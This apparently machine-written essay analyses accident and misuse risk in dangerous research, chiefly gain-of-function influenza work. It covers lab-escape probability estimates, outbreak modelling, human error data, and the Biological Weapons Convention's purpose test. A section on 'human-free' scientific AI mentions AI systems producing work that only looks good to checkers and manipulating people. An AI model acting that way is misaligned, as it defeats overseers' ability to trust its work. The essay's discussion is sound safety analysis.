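# Accident Risk and Misuse Risk in Judging Dangerous Experiments

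## Two kinds of risk, and the idea of a scientific model without people

An experiment can do harm by accident, when something escapes from the laboratory or goes wrong inside it, or through misuse, when somebody later uses its materials or results to hurt people. Governments, funders and universities have to judge both risks before they allow dangerous work. Most of what they know about judging them comes from research on pathogens, the viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease.

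Suppose a laboratory proposes to alter an influenza virus so that it spreads more easily between mammals. The scientists want to learn what a pandemic strain might look like so that vaccine makers can prepare for one. One reviewer asks how often laboratories like this one leak, and will want incident records, staff infection rates and the specifications of the air filters. Another reviewer asks who will read the paper. Air filters are irrelevant to that question, and this reviewer has to consider whether any stranger would want to start an epidemic and whether the paper would help them do it.

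Real institutions divide the work in roughly this way. At a 2014 symposium, Rebecca Moritz of the University of Wisconsin described how her university oversaw the virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka's influenza research (National Academies, *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research*, 2015). Reviewers had gone over his protocol more than 40 times since 2006. A biosafety committee approved the precautions, a subcommittee checked grants, experiments and manuscripts for possible misuse, and a separate task force brought in law enforcement.

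At the same meeting, Gerald Epstein suggested why the two reviewers tend to talk past each other. He said, admitting that he was exaggerating, that scientists see the benefits of research as tangible and bioterrorism as speculative, while security officials see the intent to do harm as tangible and the benefits as speculative. Other participants noticed that the international debate had shifted over the previous three years from the second reviewer's question to the first reviewer's. Some people took this to mean that preventing leaks would solve the whole problem. Koos van der Bruggen, of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, disagreed. He thought the security risk was very small but real, and that it needed its own experts.

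### The terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Its risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) illustrates the difference with a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. The virus is equally deadly in a sealed vial and a broken one, so an assessor cannot judge the risk from the pathogen alone. The assessor also has to know what people will do with it, where, and how well.

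Accident risk is the risk that an experiment causes harm nobody intended. The harm usually comes from a containment failure, in which a dangerous agent gets past the barriers and procedures meant to hold it. Often this involves a laboratory-acquired infection, which a worker catches from the material being handled. Misuse risk is the risk that somebody deliberately uses an experiment's materials, methods or results to do harm. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, by Williams, Lewis and colleagues, gives examples of both. In 2007 a faulty effluent pipe at a high-containment facility in Britain released foot-and-mouth virus and started an epidemic in livestock. In 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States killed five people, and the likely culprit was an employee of a biodefence laboratory who had taken the samples from work.

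Two professions deal with these risks. Biosafety aims to prevent unintended exposure and release, while biosecurity aims to prevent theft, misuse and intentional release. Many of the same measures, such as locked doors and accurate inventories, help with both. But Carol Linden, a US biodefence official, told the 2014 symposium that biosafety measures cannot fully deal with biosecurity risks. Laboratory security cannot prevent someone from misusing a result that has already been published in a journal.

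The influenza experiment is an example of gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Only the research that makes pathogens more dangerous is in dispute, and people draw its boundary in different places. David Relman, another speaker in 2014, worried about deliberately combining properties, such as high transmissibility and high lethality, but said that enhancing one of them alone did not concern him. The United States Government (2026) draws a wider boundary in its July 2026 policy, which bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, and that could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that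 infectious disease experts have made the same argument as the vaccine laboratory, objecting that the restrictions could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak.

The influenza experiment is also dual-use research, meaning research done for a good purpose whose products or results could also be used to do harm. Sometimes the dangerous product is only knowledge. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and the United States Government's definition expressly includes such hazards among the "consequences".

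### What falls between accident and misuse

The two classes do not cover everything, and negligence is the most obvious gap. A technician who skips a step to get home early does not want an outbreak, but calling the result an accident seems to understate the technician's fault. Experts classify such cases differently. Linden put the prevention of negligent release under biosecurity, alongside the prevention of theft and attack. Relman broadened "misuse" to include callous disregard for procedures and even benign neglect of them.

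AI researchers also divide the dangers of their technology into accidents and misuse, and they have had the same dispute. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that the word "accident" excuses developers for dangers they could foresee. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that a known side-effect is not an accident. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah seems right about the ordinary use of the word. If the test is whether anybody intended the harm, negligence belongs with accidents, and how much blame the negligent person deserves is a separate question.

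Other harms come from incentives more than from any one act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call these structural risks. One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Nobody meant to hurt anyone, and a more careful engineer would have faced the same pressure. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list structural risks beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and warn that these four areas can overlap and do not cover every risk.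 Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats intent as one of seven dimensions along which a risk can vary.

Intent is still the dimension that matters most here, because of a proposal about what an AI system should be allowed to know.

### Science without people

Some AI safety researchers would like to build systems that know a great deal of science and as little as possible about people. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives the main reasons. A system with a good model of human judgement can produce work that merely looks good to the people checking it, and a system with a good model of human psychology can manipulate them much more easily. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version called STEM AI, which developers would train purely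 on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Noema's *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* makes a related argument for "datarails", which are limits on an AI system's training data. Its examples of worrying material include books on neuroscience and behavioural economics.

A human-free model is a scientific model or AI system that holds no representation of what people want, believe or choose. Few existing systems come close, since developers train today's language models on enormous quantities of human writing. The cautious "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) doesn't qualify either. It has no goals of its own and only answers questions from a model of the world, but that world includes people. *AI and World Models* (2026) assumes that its theories would extend to human social and mental life.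 LawZero's *The Scientist AI* also describes training data that separates "Newton has an apple" from "Newton said 'I have an apple'", and it is hard to see how a system could use that distinction without some notion of a speaker who might be wrong.

A scientific model trained on data without people could still recommend dangerous experiments. If asked how to prepare for the next influenza pandemic, it would have to rank possible experiments by how much each would teach, and the transmissibility experiment could easily come near the top. Ranking experiments involves choosing between them, even for a system that only answers questions. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) names two dangers of using AI in scientific work: that systems will acquire and recombine dual-use knowledge, and that hazards will arise throughout an automated workflow. A human committee could review every suggestion and reject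 the bad ones, but it would have to catch all of them, and the system would keep proposing experiments without understanding half the reasons for refusing them.

### How people enter an estimate

Whether the system could do some of the refusing itself depends on what a risk estimate has to contain. Estimates of both accident and misuse risk refer to people throughout, but in four different forms.

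People appear as bodies that fall ill. Microbiologists describe an agent partly by its infectious dose, often the amount that infects half of those exposed to it. A laboratory could measure the same quantity in ferrets, and it does not depend on what the host thinks or wants. Immunity, age and chronic disease are also facts about bodies. A model that left out human bodies could not be used to identify a human pathogen as a hazard to humans, so a ban on models of humans that went this far would defeat its own purpose.

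In accident risk, people appear as operators who make mistakes. WHO cites a review which found that human factors, rather than engineering failures, caused most recent laboratory-acquired infections, and concludes that a laboratory is only as good as its "least competent worker". An assessor can treat such a worker much like a valve, as a component with a certain failure rate. Unlike valves, however, people can improvise. Baruch Fischhoff, a specialist in risk and decision-making, told the 2014 symposium, in remarks recorded by the National Academies, that people are a source of resilience as well as of vulnerability. He cited a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety whose critics complained that it could not quantify human adaptability during an accident.

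Models also represent people as populations with average behaviour. Once an infected worker leaves the building, the size of the outbreak depends on how many others each case infects. Epidemiologists summarise this in the basic reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected individual causes in a fully susceptible population. That number depends on how people live as well as on the virus, and living conditions differ between groups. Monica Schoch-Spana told the symposium about research on the 2009 influenza pandemic which proposed that social, economic and behavioural conditions had exposed racial and ethnic minorities in the United States to more of the virus. A modeller can represent all this as rates of contact and travel without considering why any particular person made a trip.

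People also appear as individuals who choose with a purpose, like the second reviewer's reader. To say how dangerous the influenza paper is, that reviewer needs to know whether somebody wants to cause an epidemic, what that person can already do, and what he or she would do differently after reading it. Ed You of the Federal Bureau of Investigation listed an adversary's capability and intent among the things an assessment must cover. Two other speakers, Gigi Gronvall and Gregory Koblentz, answered that capability is at least as hard to judge as the rest, because so little is known about who would do such a thing. The person may also be an intelligent adversary who, unlike a failing filter, observes the defences and changes plans in response.

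The form depends on how the assessor represents a person, so the same person can take all four. The employee whom investigators held responsible for the anthrax attacks would have counted in his laboratory's safety file as a body that could catch anthrax and as an operator who might spill it. In a model of an outbreak, he would have been one commuter among many. Only an estimate of misuse risk would have taken account of what he wanted.

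So which of the four may a human-free model contain, and which does each kind of risk need?

One simple answer is that judging accident risk requires information about bodies, operators and crowds, which a model without people could represent as physical facts and averages. Judging misuse risk would require representing individuals who make choices, which such a model could not do. On this view, a scientific AI without people could do the first reviewer's job but would be useless at the second's.

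This answer faces objections from both sides. Kumar and Garrabrant use "human models" broadly enough to include models of human behaviour that aren't meant to capture what people prefer, and on a strict reading that could rule out the careless technician and the commuting crowd as well. The Uber engineers also had a reason for switching off the brake, so a purpose can lie behind an accident. On the other side, analysts sometimes treat attackers as a frequency. Williams and colleagues report historical estimates of 0.68 or one bioterrorist event a year, which researchers reached by counting known cases over a period. These estimates leave out attackers' motives, and they cover the years before the influenza paper came out, while the second reviewer wants to know what happens after.

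## Accident risk: how it is calculated and where people enter

The simple answer works best for accidents that depend only on how matter behaves. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946) explained why they thought this would not happen. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the hot gas loses energy. They estimated both rates, making generous guesses about reactions that nobody had measured, and found that the gas would always radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. The calculation does not depend on people's habits or wishes.

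Particle colliders raised similar fears. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island in 2000, its laboratory asked four physicists to look into them. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) considered whether a collision might create a black hole, shift empty space into a different state, or make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Part of their answer was that the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, has survived billions of years of cosmic rays striking it at comparable energies.

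Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, applied the same argument to the larger collider near Geneva, calculating that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of its experimental programmes. The argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps flying at close to the speed of light, while two beams meeting head-on could leave something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, addressed this by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast-moving black hole. Astronomers can see that old stars of these kinds have survived.

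Calculations like these can still be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when an argument yields a tiny chance of disaster, the figure holds only if the argument is sound. The full chance has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

Suppose a safety review puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such review in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that disaster would follow in one in ten thousand of the flawed cases. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in ten million chance of disaster, a hundred times the figure in the review. Good physicists do make serious mistakes. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons of TNT. It yielded 15, because they had assumed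 that one ingredient of the fuel would hardly react.

The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-ten-thousand figure. There is no long record of flawed collider reviews showing how often the danger was real, and a mistake in a proof of safety does not make the experiment dangerous. The collider reviews are also more reliable because they use several independent arguments, which would all have to fail together. But Ord and colleagues seem right that nobody should take "one in a billion" at face value unless the people who calculated it are wrong less often than that. Human error therefore matters even here, though only in the mathematics. A human-free model could include the same correction, based on a record of its past errors.

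### From one infection to a pandemic

Analysts break a laboratory escape into stages because they can't derive its chance from the laws of physics. In these stages, a worker catches the virus and leaves the building without anyone noticing, the worker infects other people, and the local outbreak grows beyond control. Analysts estimate the chance of each stage, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply these chances together.

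Klotz (2019), in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, calculated the accident risk for laboratories that study influenza viruses with pandemic potential. Lynn Klotz is a biosecurity analyst at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington and a long-standing opponent of such research. There is very little data on escapes of potential pandemic viruses, so Klotz used a rate from laboratories that handle other dangerous agents. In the United States, these laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and report their accidents to it.

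In the program's reports for 2003 to 2017, Klotz counted ten infections that went undetected or unreported while the worker could still carry the pathogen out of the building. The registered institutions operated for a combined 4,067 years over that period. Dividing ten by 4,067 gives a rate of 0.00246 releases per institution per year, or about one release per institution every 400 years. Klotz then searched published abstracts and found 14 institutions doing the influenza work in question.

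The rest of the calculation is arithmetic. If each institution has a 0.00246 chance of a release in a year, it has a 0.99754 chance of avoiding one. Fourteen institutions working for five years make 70 institution-years, and the chance of no release in any of them is 0.99754 to the 70th power, or 0.842. The chance of at least one release is therefore 15.8%.

Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, repeat the five-year chance of 15.8% but give Klotz's annual rate as 0.003, which would produce a chance of 19% (1 − 0.997^70). They seem to have taken the rate and the five-year chance from different sources. They cite a 2012 article by Klotz and Edward Sylvester, written before most of the data came in, and Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic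 influenza viruses*, quote the same rate, 0.3%, from it.

The difference between 16% and 19% matters little compared with the other uncertainties. The table shows the results for several other rates Klotz tried. Its last column uses Klotz's assumption that 15% of releases would start a pandemic, which is discussed below.

| Where the rate comes from | Releases per institution-year | At least one release (14 institutions, five years) | Pandemic |
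|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent reports, clear cases only | 0.00246 | 16% | 2.4% |
| Select agent reports, with doubtful cases | 0.00344 | 21% | 3.2% |
| National Institutes of Health reports, low estimate | 0.016 | 68% | 10% |
| National Institutes of Health reports, high estimate | 0.0284 | 87% | 13% |
| A laboratory ten times safer than the first row | 0.000246 | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Even the first row is less certain than it looks. By the usual statistics for rare events, a count of ten infections is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 5 to 18. That range alone puts the five-year chance between 8% and 27%. Klotz also counted infected people, some of whom fell ill together. The ten infections belong to seven entries in the program's records, one of which covers three people. Seven may be the better count for estimating how often something gets out, and it lowers the chance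 to about 11%.

The rates from the National Institutes of Health are five to ten times higher. They come from incident reports that the agency requires for work with genetically engineered organisms, in which Klotz found 13 infections. To get a rate, Klotz had to guess how many institution-years of work had produced those infections. Klotz counted each of 58 institutions only from its first report onwards for the high estimate, and assumed that all 58 had been at work since 2004 for the low one. Both estimates leave out institutions that had no incidents to report, so both are probably too high. Klotz relied on the select agent figures but insisted that nobody should ignore the higher ones.

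The last row of the table comes from Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who has carried out some of the disputed experiments. He guessed that his laboratory was at least ten times safer than average, and described its design and procedures at length. Klotz (2019) replies in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* that most of these precautions concern machinery, while most incidents begin with a person's mistake. Klotz argues that human error hardly depends on the pathogen or the containment level, and that an average from other laboratories therefore applies to influenza work.

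Much depends on this claim, but Klotz's own explanations for the higher rate count against it. Klotz suggests that people handling less dangerous pathogens may take less care, and that select agent laboratories may be more diligent because the FBI helps enforce their rules. If either explanation is right, error rates depend on the setting, and a well-run influenza laboratory might have a lower rate than average. Claiming a rate ten times lower would still require stronger evidence than a guess by the laboratory's head.

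All these rates leave out pathogens that leave the laboratory alive after a failed attempt to kill them. Scientists often kill a pathogen so that they can study it under lighter precautions, but this sometimes fails. An American military laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years, believing it was dead. Klotz left such failures out because nobody collected enough data to quantify them.

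### Whether an infection becomes an outbreak

Most people who carry a virus out of a laboratory will not start a pandemic. Even if each case infects 1.5 others on average, the chain of infection can die out early by chance. How often this happens depends heavily on how unevenly people spread the disease. If nine people in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 15, the average is still 1.5, but nine escapes in ten would end with the first case. If most people infected one or two others, far more escapes would take hold.

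Klotz read two values off a graph built on this kind of reasoning. For a virus with a basic reproduction number of 1.5, the chance that one release starts a pandemic was about 40% if transmission was fairly even and about 10% if it was very uneven. Klotz added a range of 5% to 15% from Merler and colleagues and settled on 15% overall. But that range was for the chance that nobody detects the escape at all. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, had quoted the same finding correctly five years earlier.

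Multiplying a 15.8% chance of release by 15% gives a 2.4% chance of a pandemic within five years (Klotz's paper has 2.5%). Klotz estimated that a pandemic that infected 15% of the world's population and killed 2% of those infected, as in 1918, would kill about 23 million people. Multiplying that number by the annual chance that a single institution causes such a pandemic gives roughly 8,700 expected deaths per institution per year of research. With a virus no deadlier than seasonal flu, the figure falls to 109. Klotz acknowledges that nobody knows how contagious or deadly the laboratory viruses would be in humans.

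Merler and colleagues' actual findings are more useful than the number Klotz took from them. The researchers built a computer model of the Netherlands in which simulated people live in households of realistic sizes, go to school or work, and commute realistic distances. Each simulation began with one infected worker at a laboratory in a populated area. The model assigned 30% of transmission to households, 18% to schools, 19% to workplaces and the rest to the wider community. The researchers counted an escape as contained if the disease disappeared within five months and caused fewer than 1,000 cases.

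Without any intervention, the chance of an uncontained outbreak ranged from about 25% for a virus with a reproduction number of 1.1 to over 80% for one above 2. The researchers then modelled a vigorous response in which health officials found 60% of infected close contacts, acted within three days of the first warning, quarantined households and closed 90% of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. With this response, this chance fell below 10% for viruses with reproduction numbers below 1.5. Most of the contained outbreaks ended after about three infections. The researchers thought containment would be in serious doubt for a virus as contagious as the 1918 influenza, with a reproduction number of 1.8 or higher.

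These results suggest that the chance of a pandemic could be lower or higher than 15%, depending on the virus and the response. For a reproduction number above 1.5, as many as 5% of escapes went unnoticed when officials could find 60% of cases, and as many as 15% when they could find only 40%. By the time anyone recognised such an epidemic, it would be too late to trace contacts. In the simulated epidemics that nobody traced to the laboratory, nearly half the population on average caught the virus.

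The chance of an outbreak also depends on the laboratory's location. With the same response, it was 200% to 300% higher for a laboratory in Paris than for one in Rotterdam if the reproduction number was below 1.5. A laboratory in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to start an outbreak than one in London. The virus was the same in each case, and the differences came from population density, age and household size.

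Cohen and colleagues asked whether testing staff could help laboratories stop more escapes before they spread. Their simulated community had 1,000 people, 20 of whom worked in a high-containment laboratory. People had eight close contacts on average, though a few had many more. Each simulation began with one worker infected with a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2 and ran for 100 days. The researchers varied how often the laboratory tested its workers, how accurate the tests were, and how many days passed before an infected worker went into isolation. They ran each of the 192 combinations 1,000 times.

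Without routine testing, the infection grew into an outbreak of 50 or more people in 42% of the simulations. Weekly testing cut this to 20% under favourable assumptions, in which the test detected up to 80% of infections and isolation followed a day later. It cut this to 30% when the test detected at most 50% and isolation followed two days later. Testing five times a week cut it to between 12% and 19%. About a third of the outbreaks that reached 50 infections were still growing when the simulations ended.

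The 42% cannot replace Klotz's 15%, because it is the chance of 50 infections in a community of 1,000, which is far from a pandemic. It also applies only after somebody has caught the virus. The researchers say that nobody has properly established how often that happens, so their model can show that weekly testing might halve the risk, but not how large the risk was to begin with. They also assumed that tests never give false alarms. In a real laboratory, where true infections are very rare, many positive results would be wrong, and workers might stop taking them seriously.

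### Counting mistakes

All of these estimates depend on how often people in laboratories make mistakes, which researchers can measure most directly by watching them work. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that used a fluorescent tracer to reveal stray drops. Workers made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending partly on experience. At those rates, someone who performs 200 steps a day would make between one error a week and five a day. Nearly all would be harmless, so an assessor still has to estimate how many would lead to an infection.

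Analysts can also use human error rates from nuclear plants, chemical works and transport companies, which have studied such errors for decades. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific did this when it assessed gain-of-function research for the US government. This assumes that a microbiologist following a protocol makes mistakes about as often as a control-room operator following a checklist.

The third method is to collect incident reports and sort them by cause. Klotz found that human error accounted for 79% of 749 incidents reported to the Federal Select Agent Program between 2009 and 2015, and for 67% of 128 incidents reported to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Klotz's (2019) *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* classifies about 68% of the errors in the NIH incidents as failures of skill, such as dropping a container or slipping with a needle. Another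 25% were failures to follow rules, and 3% came from ignorance or bad judgement. Some of the accidents were very hard to foresee, such as one in which somebody opened a freezer door and knocked over a cage of contaminated animal bedding.

The best-known worldwide figure is that procedural errors caused 69.3% of laboratory-acquired infections. It comes from *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), which found published reports of 309 infected people. The review counted 16 escapes separately, but later writers, including Garbuglia and colleagues, have mistakenly described the 309 individual infections as 309 incidents, some of them escapes.

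The distinction matters because many people can fall ill in a single outbreak. Of the 309 people infected, 154 had caught *Salmonella* Typhimurium, 109 of them in one American outbreak among students and staff in teaching and clinical laboratories. Procedural errors caused 150 of the 154 cases. Without these 154 cases, the share of infections caused by procedural errors falls from 69% to about 41%.

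Human error is still important. The review put needlestick injuries, spills, splashes and broken vials in separate categories, although most of them presumably began with somebody's mistake. Counting them as human error brings its share to about three quarters, still excluding the *Salmonella* Typhimurium cases. The general conclusion holds, but the precise figure depends on how one sorts the cases. Procedural error also covers poor training and the wrong choice of equipment, which may be more the fault of a manager than of the person who became ill.

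### What goes unreported

Accident counts based on reports miss the accidents that nobody reports. Garbuglia and colleagues conclude that the true number of laboratory accidents is probably higher than the known number, because many countries do not require reporting. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, found that every existing list of such events was incomplete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting. Official records can also miss many cases. When the US Government Accountability Office looked for cases in which scientists had failed to kill a pathogen before moving it, it found 11 that the Federal Select Agent Program had missed, in addition to the 10 the program knew about.

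The totals also depend on how researchers search for cases. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice as many as the earlier review, whose coverage ended only three years sooner. The second search probably turned up cases that the first had missed, since it seems unlikely that laboratories became so much more dangerous in three years.

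Klotz argues that under-reporting need not distort the percentage of incidents that human error causes. If laboratories report only half of their incidents, the recorded human errors and the recorded total both fall by half, so the percentage stays the same. This holds only if people are equally willing to report every kind of incident. A technician may be more willing to report a broken centrifuge than their own carelessness, in which case the true share of human error is higher than the records show. Under-reporting does distort the rate of releases per year, which is used to estimate risk.

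Canada offers a partial check, because it requires licensed laboratories to report exposures. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, counted 71 confirmed incidents among 1,052 licences. One was a confirmed infection and two more were suspected. The infection rate was therefore between 0.1% and 0.3% per licence per year, close to Klotz's rate of 0.25%. The agreement may be partly luck, because Klotz was trying to count infections that escaped notice, while the Canadian count includes only those that were noticed, and most Canadian licences cover less dangerous pathogens.

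The Department of Homeland Security made two very different estimates of the accident risk at a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas. According to Klotz and Sylvester, it first put the chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection at about 70% over the building's 50-year life, then revised the figure to 0.11%, more than 600 times lower. A committee of the National Research Council rejected the new number. Its objections included "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates" and the way the department had treated failures that depend on one another. A 0.11% chance over 50 years is about one in 45,000 a year, and the chance that the analysts had made a serious mistake was surely much greater than that, which is the problem Ord and colleagues described.

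### Why averages are usually enough

Accident risk, at least for pathogens, depends on people as well as physical facts. The release rate mostly reflects human error, and the size of an outbreak depends on where people live and whom they meet. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, found a related pattern in 1,126 reported incidents. Whether anyone died depended mainly on how virulent the pathogen was, while whether five or more people fell ill depended more on the kind of work, the staff and the setting. An assessor therefore needs to consider how the pathogen affects the human body, how staff make errors, and how the population lives and mixes.

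An assessor can usually calculate accident risk without modelling people as individuals who make purposeful choices, even though many accidents involve choices. In 1990, a young scientist at a Soviet laboratory broke the rules by handling blood serum from animals infected with Marburg virus, because he believed the virus had died in storage. According to Klotz's supplementary material, he began to feel ill at work, went home without telling the medical service, and had ten guests to his house the next day. He survived, and luckily nobody else caught the disease.

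His beliefs and wishes explain everything he did, but an assessor can estimate how likely such a thing is to happen again without understanding him. The assessor only needs to know how often workers break a rule of that kind, how often they go home without reporting symptoms, and how many people they usually meet. The Canadian system treats such cases the same way, combining lapses of concentration and deliberate corner-cutting in a category called "human factors", which reporters cited in 62% of incidents. Combining them makes little difference to someone who only wants the rate, but it is unhelpful to somebody trying to improve a laboratory, because the two call for different remedies.

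Average accident rates are useful here because nobody makes these mistakes on purpose. Thousands of workers make them for unrelated reasons, and the total stays fairly steady from year to year as long as working conditions do. Nobody studies a new safety cabinet to find a way to cause an accident despite it. Technicians also don't time their mistakes to coincide with a failed exhaust fan, so an assessor can estimate the chance of a mistake and the chance of a failed fan separately and multiply them.

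Human error and equipment failure are sometimes related. An underfunded laboratory may have both tired technicians and neglected fans, and multiplying separate averages would then make the combination look much too rare. Workers may also become careless when they have better equipment. An assessor can correct for both problems without a theory of what the workers want, by measuring how often the failures occur together or how the error rate changes after new equipment arrives.

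The calculation can also use averages for the public's behaviour, but they have to be local. Merler and colleagues found that closing schools within 30 kilometres was a good compromise for the Netherlands. An earlier plan for Thailand had used a much smaller distance because most Thai commuters travel less than 5 kilometres.

The behavior of officials is harder to represent with an average. In *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) list 70 reported leaks since 1901, of which 56 infected people in the community. They studied seven of the best-documented cases and found that delayed government action and poor communication were recurring problems. In 1979, workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter and failed to replace it, and the anthrax that escaped killed at least 66 people. The authorities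 blamed contaminated meat and denied the accident for more than a decade.

In an outbreak model, a cover-up is a longer delay before anyone responds, and it can determine whether the outbreak is contained. For a virus with a reproduction number of 1.2, Merler and colleagues found that containment could work even after a delay of 30 days if officials traced enough contacts. For reproduction numbers above about 1.5, the delay could be no more than three to five days. A modeller can take the average delay from past leaks, but there are few of them, and they happened under very different governments. To predict how long a particular government would stay silent, it would help to know what its officials feared, so even an estimate of accident risk benefits from some understanding of motives.

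Incident reports raise a similar difficulty. If a regulator starts punishing laboratories for their accidents, the number of reports may fall while the number of accidents stays the same. A model that doesn't account for people's reasons for hiding accidents could treat the drop in reports as an improvement in safety. Cohen and colleagues suggest anonymously testing laboratory workers' blood for antibodies, which would reveal past infections that workers had never noticed or had chosen not to report.

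## Misuse risk: purposes, choices and adversaries who adapt

To establish misuse, an investigator has to know what somebody was trying to do, which isn't necessary to establish that a virus escaped. A laboratory growing a bacterium for a weapon may keep the same strain in the same equipment as one growing it for a vaccine.

### The purpose test

International law distinguishes these two laboratories by their purposes. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty does not list forbidden agents. A list would be easier to enforce, but it would obstruct medical work on the agents it named and leave governments free to make weapons from anything it omitted. The purpose test also covers agents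 not yet discovered.

Under this test, an agent can become lawful or unlawful without changing physically. In 1975 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told Congress that it had kept a small store of a toxin after President Nixon had ordered the government to destroy such stocks. Some of that same toxin later went to researchers for peaceful purposes.

The words "types" and "quantities" give inspectors something physical to examine. In the 1990s Iraq told United Nations inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported far more nutrient medium for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced agents for biological weapons. This physical evidence became incriminating only because the inspectors knew roughly what hospitals need and suspected the Iraqi government of lying.

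Defensive research is the hardest case for the test, because learning how an attack might work can involve doing part of what an attacker would do. In September 2001 the *New York Times* described several secret American projects of this kind. In one, the Pentagon built a small germ factory from equipment sold on the open market to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The factory produced only harmless microbes. In another, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. The government considered both projects defensive.

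The bomblet is harder to justify than the factory. A separate clause of the treaty bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use biological agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and it makes no exception for protective work. One can argue that a copy built to test defences was not designed for hostile purposes, or that a bomblet is a weapon whatever its builder intended. American officials disagreed about this at the time. The first reading fits the rest of the treaty better, but it means other countries have to take the builder's word about the purpose. If American intelligence had found the same bomblet at a Russian test site, few people in Washington would have believed it was defensive.

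Purposes can also differ within one building. The biodefence laboratory that employed the likely culprit in the 2001 anthrax attacks held its samples for a protective purpose. When he took some of them, they would no longer have passed the convention's test of purpose, although no instrument could have detected the change. A model that leaves out people could include the type and quantity of an agent, but not the purpose that makes holding it lawful or unlawful.

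### When somebody else does the harm

A scientist might accept all this and still say that misuse is somebody else's responsibility. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of the idea behind this reply in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Suppose someone throws a lighted cigarette into the undergrowth at the edge of a forest, and a breeze spreads the flames to the trees. Most people would say that the smoker caused the forest fire, even though it needed the breeze. Now suppose the flames were about to go out when a second person deliberately poured petrol on them. Hart and Honoré argued that the second person, not the smoker, then caused the forest fire. They held that people don't trace the cause of a harm back beyond a free, deliberate and informed act that aims at it.

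On this view, a terrorist who used the influenza paper to start an epidemic would be its cause, not the virologist who wrote the paper. A technician's carelessness would not break the chain of causation in the same way, because the technician doesn't choose the harm. Responsibility can therefore depend on whether an epidemic began through accident or misuse, even when the same virus kills the same number of people.

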